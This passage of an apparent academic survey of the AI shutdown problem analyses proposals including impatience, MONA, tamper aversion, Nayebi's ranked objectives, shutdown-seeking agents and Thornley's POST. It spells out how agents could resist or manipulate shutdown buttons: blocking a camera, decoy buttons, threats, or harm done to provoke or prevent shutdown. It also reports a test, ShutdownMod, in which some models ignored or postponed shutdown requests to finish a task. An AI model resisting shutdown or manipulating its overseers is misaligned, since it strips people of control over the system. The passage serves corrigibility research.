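| Discount factor γ | Chance of shutdown at each step | Highest cost worth paying, in steps of reward |
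|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.33 |

The negative number means the last agent won't resist even if C is zero, because it would lose more by missing a step of work than it would gain from a safer future. With C at zero, an agent gains by resisting only if its discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 when p, the chance of shutdown per step, is 1%. Since p can't exceed 1, an agent with γ below 0.5 never resists in this model.

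The formula also shows how the two escapes depend on each other. For any fixed discount factor γ, the agent will never accept a cost as high as γ/(1 − γ), so a high enough cost deters it. But as γ approaches 1, that limit grows without bound while the value of carrying on never exceeds 1/p, so no fixed cost deters every patient agent.

These numbers assume that resistance always succeeds and that reward is constant, which limits what we can infer from them. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the agent in the first row would need about a 51% chance of success to make resisting worthwhile, even if it gave up no reward to try, because carrying on is worth 50.25 and success is worth 99. People could therefore deter this agent by making its attempts likely to fail. Assuming a constant reward also makes impatience look safer than it may be. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 whose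 reward doubles at every step values each future step as much as the present one, and would give up a great deal of reward now to keep running.

### How far ahead a useful agent must look

Thornley considers impatient agents a promising avenue, but he warns of a trade-off between usefulness and shutdownability. A more patient agent is more useful, but it is also willing to sacrifice more to manipulate the button. For him, the key question is whether people can ensure that manipulation always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

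Whether impatience prevents manipulation depends partly on timing. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would have to start tampering 50 steps before a press. It would give up only about half a fact now to gain 101 facts 50 steps later, whether through tampering or any other preparation. If tampering brings results as quickly as ordinary work, an agent patient enough to do the work is also patient enough to tamper, so impatience works best as an escape when the agent's task is short and interference is slow.

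Thorstad calls performance that designers give up for safety a "safety tax", and argues that whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. His argument concerns a different design but applies equally to impatience. Saklakov notes that a very short-sighted agent may be less worrying but ineffective at long tasks.

### Letting somebody else look ahead

A short-sighted agent might still be useful if people did the long-term planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method of this kind at Google DeepMind, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Hudson's transformed agent relies on a similar idea, since it receives a forecast of its future task reward with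 each action.

The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly by doing something its designers would not want, but one of the experiments resembles the shutdown problem. An agent in a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going into the hole. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. It gives up a little reward early on to keep running and earn more later, the kind of trade in Thornley's theorem.

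When approval was accurate, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task well. Even with large errors, though, they could find a horizon at which it performed well and left the camera alone, at least in this small world.

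A short horizon can even make an agent more useful when the reward is flawed. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. A model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality ones.

These results complicate Thornley's claim that an agent without Minimal Patience would be of little use. If utility means the reward for each action, a MONA agent lacks even Minimal Patience, yet it can carry out long plans because the reward includes an overseer's forecast. If utility means facts found, the agent may well satisfy Patience, since it will give up facts now for more later when the overseer approves. But it can then violate Pareto Indifference, because an overseer who disapproves of tampering will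 score a trajectory lower if it includes tampering, even if the agent finds the same facts and shuts down at the same step.

The safety of such an agent therefore depends heavily on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval. The method also doesn't prevent harmful acts that take only one step, which could include disabling a badly protected button. Reward hacking returned when the researchers based approval on how a simulated run turned out. Similarly, an overseer who scored actions by the number of facts eventually found would probably reward the agent for disabling its button.

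The method also reduces performance. An agent trained this way is unlikely to discover a very good plan that its overseer can't understand, such as the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues thought this sacrifice unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. MONA removes one incentive to learn long-term schemes, but a model may already have acquired longer-term aims from other parts of its training. The same problem could affect Thornley's suggestion of giving less reward for what happens later, because the agent's own preferences may not match the discount in its reward.

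It is also unclear how well the method works when the approval comes from a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the camera experiment with several sources of approval, including learned ones. The agents with learned approval performed poorly, but they were trained less than the agents in the original experiment, so it is unknown whether more training would make them competent or lead them to block the camera.

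## Aversion to touching the button, and safety goals ranked above the task

An impatient agent leaves its shutdown button alone only while it would lose more by tampering than it would gain. Designers could instead train an agent to dislike the act of tampering. The agent would then have what Thornley calls a terminal reason to leave the button alone, however little time or energy tampering would take.

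### Disliking the act

The First Theorem doesn't cover an agent that is averse to touching the button, because the theorem assumes that agents don't care whether they have tried to influence it. The fact-finder, for example, finds 8 facts if the button is pressed and 20 if it isn't. Jamming the button lowers the chance of a press by 0.2, so the agent gains 2.4 facts on average. If it dislikes jamming as much as losing 5 facts, it leaves the button alone, even though it still prefers that the button not be pressed.

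This escape allows the agent to be patient, discriminating and free of preferential gaps, so it need not lose much usefulness. Developers also have an obvious way to train for it: they can reward an agent for leaving the button alone just as they reward it for good work. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. The argument fails if what the agent learns doesn't carry over to situations unlike its training.

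### Penalties and the search for exceptions

In 2015, Soares and colleagues considered a programmed version of this idea, in which the utility function penalizes the agent for deceiving its programmers, blocking the shutdown button or building agents without buttons. The agent still gains if its programmers believe something false, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues think running such a search is dangerous even if the agent finds nothing, because it would harm people if it succeeded. They compare the penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

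This argument about incentives holds only if the definition leaves a gap that the agent would gain from exploiting. The fact-finder above has such a gap. It dislikes jamming but still prefers the long run, so if talking people out of a press doesn't count as jamming, it can gain its 2.4 facts that way without penalty.

### Too narrow or too weak

Thornley has the same worry about a dislike that an agent learns in training. Developers might put an agent where it can block someone's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough training, it reliably lets the person through. It may have learned to avoid button manipulation in general, or only to avoid standing in the way. If the latter, it could still threaten people, build a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. Developers could train against each of these, but the agent might then learn a separate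 dislike of each method and find a new one. Thornley thinks this is a real possibility because no simple formula defines button manipulation, and nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell what an agent has learned.

Thorstad is more optimistic about how learned norms generalise. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before, and he argues that current AI systems extend what they learn in much the same way. That is evidence against the most extreme version of the worry. But training data contains many examples of theft and far fewer of manipulating a shutdown button.

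The dislike may also be too weak. The fact-finder's 5-fact dislike is enough when a long run yields 20 facts, but it stops working once a long run yields more than 33. If the agent finds a way to collect 2,000, jamming gains 0.2 × 1,992 = 398.4 facts, which far outweighs the dislike. Thornley cites his Third Theorem here, because a patient agent will make sacrifices to influence the button, and overcoming a dislike may be one of them. The theorem applies to this agent only if its utility at each step already includes the dislike. He concludes that a trained aversion can be at most part of a solution.

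Recent tests suggest that both worries are realistic. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of tasks and 11.7% on another. In replayed sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request's signature. Kimi K3 confirmed one request but postponed shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". These tests measure obedience rather than tampering, and four of the seven models complied every time in the developer sessions. Still, they show that a model's willingness to stop can vary a lot with the setting, and that models sometimes put finishing a task ahead of shutting down.

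### Nayebi's Proposition 1

A designer might respond to the worry about strength by making the penalty for tampering enormous. Nayebi's Proposition 1 is relevant because it covers any agent that maximises a single stream of rewards. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it with each observation. It maximises the expected discounted sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1.

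The model is finite and contains three special elements:

- *OFF*, an action that moves the agent to a null state where it gets a reward of 0 forever.
- *REWIRE*, an action that permanently replaces all subsequent rewards with a constant r̄, which is more than twice the highest genuine reward.
- *Catastrophic states*, which people regard as bad but in which the agent's flawed reward is positive whatever it does.

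The proposition states that no single scalar reward function (one number per step) can satisfy all five items on the longer list in every such environment. The proof has three steps.

1. OFF is worth 0, so the agent does not choose it whenever it expects a positive total from continuing.
2. REWIRE is worth r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, or r̄/(1 − γ). Without tampering the agent gets less than half of that, so it tampers whenever it can.
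3. Add a hidden passage from each catastrophic state to a new state with a reward of r̄/2, which is more than any genuine reward. The best plan now leads through the catastrophe.

Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth items on the list. This conclusion seems to depend almost entirely on the second step. Once the agent has rewired itself, every action earns the same reward, so it has no reason to do its task. The first step is weaker because nobody presses a button in this model. The agent chooses OFF itself, and a reward function could make continuing worth less than 0 once people have asked for shutdown. The third step conflicts with the second, because an agent that can rewire itself earns r̄ per step and doesn't need a passage that yields half as much.

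The proof also treats the agent as receiving r̄ in the same step in which it tampers, so there is no step in which a penalty could count. Suppose instead that the penalty applies in that step and r̄ starts in the next. Let γ be 0.9 and let honest work earn 1 per step, for a total of 10. If r̄ is 3, tampering is worth 27 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 17 deters the agent. If r̄ is 300, tampering is worth 2,700 minus the penalty, and a penalty of 17 makes almost no difference. The class has no upper limit on r̄, so no fixed penalty deters tampering in every case. But if designers could cap what tampering yields, they could choose a penalty that works.

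Hudson's transformed agent falls outside the proposition for another reason: it cares only about the reward for its current action.

### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi proposes giving the agent five separate scores instead of one opaque reward. He first studies a single-round game in which the agent can send a message and then either disables the off-switch and acts, waits for a human's decision, or switches itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The human and the agent may each have incomplete information.

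| Priority | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, less for any change |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals stays the same, down to −1 |
| 5 | Task | between −B and B |

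The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Write w₁ to w₅ for the weights, which must decrease from first to last, and c for the size of the smallest possible impact penalty. Three conditions keep the weights far enough apart:

- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅
- w₄ > 2Bw₅/c

For example, if B is 10 and c is 0.1, the weights 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet all three conditions. An agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result scores 313 − 202 − 201 − 10 = −100. If it acts without permission but does everything else perfectly, it scores −313 + 202 + 10 = −101, which is lower, so it waits.

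Theorem 1 states that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its measured impact at zero, and does its task as well as possible within those limits. This holds whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also notes that, unlike the off-switch game of 2017, the design doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

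The theorem follows fairly directly from the scores, since an agent that scores highest by waiting will wait. It is also unclear whether separate scores escape Proposition 1. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi acknowledges that the design adds the scores together but says the gaps between the weights avoid the earlier result. However, a weighted sum of the five scores is still a single number. The design succeeds because the game contains no action like REWIRE with a reward greater than all five scores combined. Nayebi would build the scores in permanently, and the 2026 version also treats any change to the agent's values as an impact.

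### Learned scores and longer tasks

Developers would have to estimate the scores. Nayebi suggests, for instance, measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to stopping, and truthfulness by checking the model's statements against reference material. Theorem 2 allows for errors in these estimates. Let ε be the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its estimated total score. The chance that the agent acts without permission, lies or has a measurable impact is at most Cε, where C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example, C is about 11, so ε must be below 0.0009 to guarantee that this chance is below 1%.

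The theorem uses the largest error over every possible history, including histories unlike anything in training, so a low average error on test data would not be enough. Larger weights can widen the gaps, but they also magnify errors in the safety scores.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, in which the agent can also create subagents. The design meets the rule about subagents by assumption, because it defines them as inheriting the five scores. The theorem also requires the agent to discount later rewards heavily, since they could otherwise outweigh the loss from a violation now. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bw₅.

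Larger weights can achieve this only for discount factors below 0.1, whereas Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 at best. The limit is lower because the margin for low impact is less than w₄, while M is more than 4.5 times w₄. M is that large because the first three weights all exceed w₄ and the first is more than 1.5 times w₄. By Thornley's standard, the fact-finder needs a discount factor of about 0.495 to be useful. Nayebi recommends limiting the size of rewards for more patient agents but doesn't work out the resulting guarantee.

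The bound also worsens quickly with time. At a discount factor close to 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about a billion. Only an agent with perfect scores and perfect planning avoids this.

A corrigible agent can still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a task that is worth −2 if it goes ahead and −1 if the human stops it. If the human approves everything, the agent waits, tells the truth and then does the harmful task. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, he adds Carey and Everitt's assumptions about vigilance and caution. Over many rounds, his guarantee also requires every safe round to yield the maximum task score, B, and the formula then allows no error.

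### Agents that somebody has modified

If hackers overwrote the five scores, people would want to check whether the modified agent was still safe. Nayebi's Proposition 4 shows that no program can do this for every agent and environment. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and takes one forbidden action if the program ever stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that rely on current proposals for overseeing AI, such as debates between AI systems.

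The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and it doesn't apply when people only need to check a fixed number of steps. A program can do that limited check in a reasonable time without revealing private data (Proposition 5). It runs the agent repeatedly in simulation, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports that the agent is safe if the estimated rate of bad behaviour is below 1/4.

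That threshold is much too lenient to support the claim. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one that never misbehaves within the horizon, but an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. Even without noise, people would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. An agent that waits until just after the horizon to misbehave would pass no matter how many runs people make.

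### Strength, breadth and usefulness

Within Nayebi's model, strict ranking answers the worry that an aversion may be too weak. The task score can't exceed B, so finding 2,000 facts instead of 20 can never justify disabling the switch. Outside the model, developers would still have to know that a trained agent ranks its objectives this way. Thornley points out that nobody can yet verify the strength of an aversion, and the same is true of a ranking.

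The scores may still be too narrow. In the game, disabling the switch is a labelled move, but a real agent has many ways to interfere, and someone must decide which ones each score covers. The truthfulness score doesn't penalise a sincere threat, because the threat contains no false statement. Nayebi expects the impact score to catch statements that are true but misleading, which works only if designers have chosen goals that register the effect. A decoy button lowers the score for switch access only if that score treats pressing the decoy as an attempt to switch off the agent. The 2015 objection about searching for exceptions applies again wherever the scores have a gap, because the agent still has a task to maximise.

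The ranking can also make the agent much less useful. The agent asks permission before every action, so it can work only as fast as people can review its proposals. It will also give up any amount of task performance for the slightest measured reduction in impact. This is the opposite of the tradeoff in Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper, where the agent accepted any harm after shutdown for a slight gain at its task. On the building site, almost every crane lift changes what the agent can do next, so the choice of impact measure could determine whether it builds anything. Nayebi notes that if only one message has the lowest impact, the agent must send that message, whatever its task is.

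The score for switch access has a similar drawback. It penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, so it can penalise the agent as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. The agent could still report the fault, as Soares and colleagues wanted, but somebody else might have to repair it.

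## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

The designs so far try to remove or outweigh an agent's reasons for influencing its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose giving an AI a single final goal, its own shutdown, and arranging things so that it usually has to do useful work to get there. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because people don't share the AI's goal but benefit from what it does to reach it.

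The second part of the design is an "unfriendly environment", which keeps the AI from shutting down until it has done enough work or developed a dangerous ability. If developers worry that an AI will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts down, revealing the new ability to its developers. If they worry about internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying.

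Eric Zhang posted a similar idea, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023), twelve days before Goldstein put a draft online. The post suggests setting a problem that an AI can notice only if it understands its own situation. Conitzer suggests puzzles about what other people believe, since solving them should be easier than manipulating a real person.

### Why such an agent has little reason to protect itself

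The coffee argument doesn't apply to this agent, because staying on doesn't help it reach its goal. Goldstein and Robinson also consider a subtler danger they call entrenchment. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips never becomes completely certain that it has them. Even after making a million, it can become slightly more confident by making or checking more, so it keeps using resources. An AI that has shut down can't do this. Nor can an AI wrongly believe that it has shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. The AI would therefore have to take any extreme precautions before shutting down.

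### Training for shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward each time it presses the button. They recognise that the AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. An AI that valued only being off, however, might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer therefore suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut down by pressing the button.

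Another option is to make every reward negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises its expected total reward. Once it stops receiving observations and acting, it gets 0. They prove two results:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly end its existence at once, provided that another action has a positive value (Theorem 7).
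- If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

Suppose a fact-finder can get a reward of 0.5 at each of ten steps, for a total of 5, or stop now and get 0. It carries on. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, carrying on gives a total of −5, so it stops. Subtracting a constant usually doesn't change an agent's choices, but here the agent can avoid the subtractions by stopping early. If it can't stop, it still prefers a reward of −0.2 to one of −0.9, so it has a reason to do its task well.

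These theorems describe an agent that maximises its reward, which a trained system may not do. In the comments on the draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the pseudonymous commenter Gwern argued that an AI trained in a small world with a button would learn to look for the button only in that world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different failure, in which an agent comes to value the steps it takes towards shutdown and may stay on to keep collecting rewards for them.

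Shutdown is also hard to define. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI counts as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold. Gwern asked what that would mean for a system made of many running copies of a language model, some of them altered. Goldstein proposed that such a system is off when it stops adding to its stored memories, but Gwern answered that the system could keep the same information in another file and carry on.

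### A requirement the design breaks on purpose

An agent that prefers that its shutdown button be pressed will reliably cause the press when it can do so without giving anything up, by the second clause of Thornley's First Theorem. The Third Theorem suggests that it may also make sacrifices to do so. The designers of a shutdown-seeking agent accept this behavior, so the agent can satisfy every condition of both theorems. It counts as a failure only if agents are required not to cause their own shutdown.

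Thornley treats causing the shutdown button to be pressed, like preventing it, as a challenge to human control over the button. The requirement to pursue goals competently already covers the problem that an agent that switches itself off does no work. A better reason to forbid causing a press is that the agent might mistreat people to get them to press the button. This supports a narrower ban, on causing a press through harm, threats or deception, and doesn't count against an agent that presses a button people have deliberately left within its reach.

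Thorstad's reason for dropping the ban entirely works best for an agent that seeks shutdown because it is about to do harm, but Goldstein and Robinson's agent always seeks shutdown. Thorstad's remaining requirements would also allow an agent to threaten a catastrophe unless people switched it off, since such an agent never resists a request to shut down. Dropping the full ban therefore seems justified only if something like the narrower ban replaces it.

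### Harm done to provoke a shutdown

The most serious objection, which Soares and colleagues raised alongside Theorem 2, is that an agent that can't reach its own button may deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. The programmers built the button to stop an agent that behaves badly, so behaving badly is an effective way to get it pressed.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step it runs and 0 once it is off. If it controls the shutdown button, it presses the button immediately and receives a total reward of 0. Harming anyone first would only delay shutdown, so the objection fails in this case. Doing any work would also delay shutdown, so the agent does none. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent like this as fairly safe but not very useful.

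Suppose the agent operates the cranes on a building site, and people will press the shutdown button when the building is finished, in ten steps. The agent loses 10 points if it finishes the building. If it drops a load on a half-built wall, people press the button after one step and it loses only 1 point, so it drops the load.

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since the AI would shut down and people could start again with another. Commenters pointed out that doing something terrible would be easier than finishing most hard tasks. One compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get money for a staple factory and the other to get itself shut down. The first risks being switched off and making no more staples, while switching off the second would give it what it demanded. Another commenter thought people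 should commit to giving in at once. That might prevent some explosions, but the agent could then get itself shut down by making a threat instead of doing any work.

The published paper doesn't repeat the claim that manipulation would do no significant harm. Goldstein and Robinson now treat manipulation as a sign that people have designed the environment badly and can improve it. For example, an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals might make disturbing ones so that people turn it off. Its developers could then change the setup and try again. This answer is reasonable for pictures, but on the building site the first failure could kill someone.

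Their specific remedy is a "slow shutdown". After the agent misbehaves, people reduce its computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed things up. If this lasts 15 steps, dropping the load costs the agent 1 + 15 = 16, so it finishes the building instead. The remedy depends on the agent caring how soon it shuts down, and on people keeping to the plan. If r is the probability that they panic and switch it off straight away, dropping the load costs

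1 + 15(1 − r)

on average. This is less than 10 when r is above 0.4. The agent can raise r by doing more damage, so slow shutdown may deter minor harm while encouraging serious harm.

The draft also suggested two buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" that the AI wants and one for a "sad shutdown" that people could threaten it with. But this gives the agent a reason to disable the sad button. Slow shutdown has the same drawback, because the agent would want to stop people from reducing its computing power. Both remedies therefore bring back some of the resistance the design was meant to remove.

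The main defence is to make sure that any ability to do harm also gives the agent a way to shut down. Conitzer argues, for instance, that an AI able to manipulate people could probably get someone to visit a website, and a single visit could switch the AI off. But the crane agent can already drop a load because its job is to control the crane, so a tripwire that detects new abilities won't catch it. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective environments are impossible, which nobody has proved. Still, the crane case suggests that the design suits only agents whose work gives them no easy way to do serious harm.

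### Getting useful work done

Goldstein and Robinson's agent does tasks because people offer to shut it down in return. Conitzer also considers giving the AI a secondary goal to pursue if it can't shut itself down. The AI would run inside a weak inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with an easy-to-use shutdown button just outside. A much stronger outer sandbox would surround both the inner sandbox and the button. If the AI couldn't leave the inner sandbox to reach the button, it would turn to its secondary goal.

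Such an AI might spend all its time looking for a way to shut down. Conitzer thinks designers can make giving up after a short attempt its best option. He prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves. Otherwise people could depend on an AI for years before it solved the puzzle and shut down.

A secondary goal can also delay shutdown. An AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives might postpone pressing the button until it has done its other task as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. The agent that works only for payment lacks this reason to wait, but it has more reason to provoke people into shutting it down early.

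### Restarts and subagents

An agent that has shut down may not stay off. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences to stop anyone from permanently disabling it while it is off. This is more likely if it has a secondary goal to return to, as in Conitzer's version.

An agent that wants to stay off permanently has a different reason to worry about people, since they might restart it. Commenters on both 2023 posts suggested that it might first kill everyone to prevent that. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI that tried to disempower humanity might be stopped, so it would do better to shut down.

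Suppose the agent controls the button and cares only about staying off. If it presses the button now, people will restart it with probability q. If it first tries to disable everyone who could restart it, they will defeat it and keep it running with probability b. It attacks if b is less than q. For a weak agent, b is close to 1, so it presses the button. For an agent much more capable than its controllers, b could be very small, but q might not be, because developers are supposed to learn from each shutdown and try again. A new version may not count as the same agent, but Goldstein and Robinson mention the danger that an AI might identify with all its copies and try to destroy the world to keep them all off.

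An agent that cared only about stopping soon, and not about what happened afterwards, would avoid these problems. Zhang had this short-sighted goal in mind, but nobody has shown how to reliably train an agent to have it.

Subagents are also a problem. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to have the same worries about building a new AI that people have, and so to make its subagents seek shutdown too. Gwern objected that an AI whose goal concerns only its own shutdown has no reason to care what other AIs do. This objection seems right about what happens after the parent shuts down. If the parent can save a step by writing crane software that ignores the button, it will do so, then switch itself off and leave the cranes moving. The parent may care about a subagent that could delay the parent's shutdown, but that is a much weaker safeguard than the rule about subagents requires.

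### What a proof would need

Conitzer sketches a theorem that would make the tripwire reliable. He describes each AI by a list of its ability levels. For every dangerous list c, he assumes that there is a lower list a such that:

1. Abilities at or above a are enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI with abilities between a and c before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
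4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that people never build an AI with dangerous abilities, because they would first test a weaker one that shuts itself down, and they would stop there.

The proof is simple because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden large jumps in ability. Conitzer also doubts that people would stop, since developers could respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI did its job. Goldstein and Robinson's plan to try again after each shutdown could easily turn into this process.

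They also suggest a more limited use, in which developers build shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods and then deploy AIs with other goals. The objection about harm is weakest here, because developers can put a shutdown button near a test agent and give it no control over equipment such as cranes. None of the theorems rules out this use. But the deployed AIs would have ordinary goals and no tripwire, so developers would still have to solve the shutdown problem for them.

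## Agents with no preference between shorter and longer trajectories

Thornley's Second and Third Theorems assume Completeness, so they don't cover an agent with preferential gaps. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes putting the gaps between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

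- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the fact-finder can again find 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. If it satisfies POST, it can still prefer more facts to fewer between trajectories of the same length, but it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that combine a short trajectory with a long one. Under the Second Theorem, an agent without gaps could lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs.

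Both proofs assume Completeness, which means that an agent with no preference between two options must be indifferent between them, so any improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. Neither proof covers an agent that still has no preference after one option is improved.

People with a preferential gap between two options usually come to prefer one if it improves enough. For someone torn between careers as a surgeon and a violinist, a large enough rise in the surgeon's salary could settle the choice. Under POST, an agent never forms a preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if the long one contains a million facts and the short one contains none. Thornley sees no reason why a large enough improvement must create a preference.

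POST's main attraction is its simplicity. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want, since an agent is allowed to gain more time by pleasing its user but not by manipulating them. The length of a trajectory is much easier to observe. POST also doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Thornley wants it to work even for an agent that cares only about paperclips, as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give the agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

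### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. This seems to create a problem, because an agent that chooses randomly between short and long trajectories might resist shutdown half the time.

Thornley answers that a competent agent always chooses between lotteries rather than guaranteed trajectories, because every action leaves some chance of every length. Resisting shutdown might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but the trajectory could be short or long either way. Thornley calls these *same-length lotteries*. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn from evidence that it was wrong, and would accept a bet against that length at any odds.

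POST therefore has to be extended from trajectories to lotteries. Thornley does this partly with Negative Dominance, the condition that, roughly, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Given this condition and two others, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

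The next condition concerns paying to change the odds. Imagine an ice-cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour, and the owner offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Someone with no preference among the flavours would keep the dollar. Thornley expects competent agents to behave in the same way, and names the condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. In symbols, let

X = p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ and Y = q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ

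with every probability above zero. Suppose the agent has no preference between any two of the lotteries X₁ to Xₙ, weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one. Then it prefers X to Y, whatever the probabilities are.

If X₁, X₂ and so on are the parts of X with different trajectory lengths, POST implies that the agent has no preference between them. The result is *Neutrality*, under which the agent choosing between two same-length lotteries picks the one that does at least as well at every length and better at some length. An example is the earlier case in which jamming the button leaves the fact-finder with two fewer facts whatever happens.

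| Action | Chance of a press | Facts if pressed | Facts if not pressed | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 0.3 | 8 | 20 | 16.4 |
| Jam the button | 0.1 | 6 | 18 | 16.8 |

An agent that maximises expected facts jams the button. A neutral agent compares 8 with 6 and 20 with 18, and leaves it alone.

Thornley generalizes this example by adding two conditions. The first is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that does at least as well at every trajectory length and better at some length. The second, Maximality, is that an agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, and picks randomly among the rest. When both conditions hold, a neutral agent never resists shutdown. If every way of causing shutdown is worse, in the same sense, than some way of not causing it, then by the same argument the agent never causes shutdown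 either, so it meets both halves of the second requirement.

Thornley thinks resisting shutdown almost always uses up some of the agent's resources. Even a small loss is enough to deter an agent with no preference between shorter and longer trajectories, whereas the deterrents in the Third Theorem had to outweigh everything a patient agent could gain by staying on.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality often doesn't determine which option is better. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step. Taking the $1 is better if people shut the agent down before the next step, and investing is better if they don't. A useful agent needs some way to weigh these options against each other.

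Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, supplies one. Write u_L(X) for the expected utility of lottery X, given that the trajectory has length L. For any two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

sum of u_L(X) over all possible lengths > sum of u_L(Y) over all possible lengths

The scores don't include the probabilities of the trajectory lengths. In the example, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

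Besides Neutrality, the proof uses four conditions:

- *Expected utility within each length*: among lotteries with a single length, the agent satisfies the usual axioms, including Completeness. This gives a utility function for each length.
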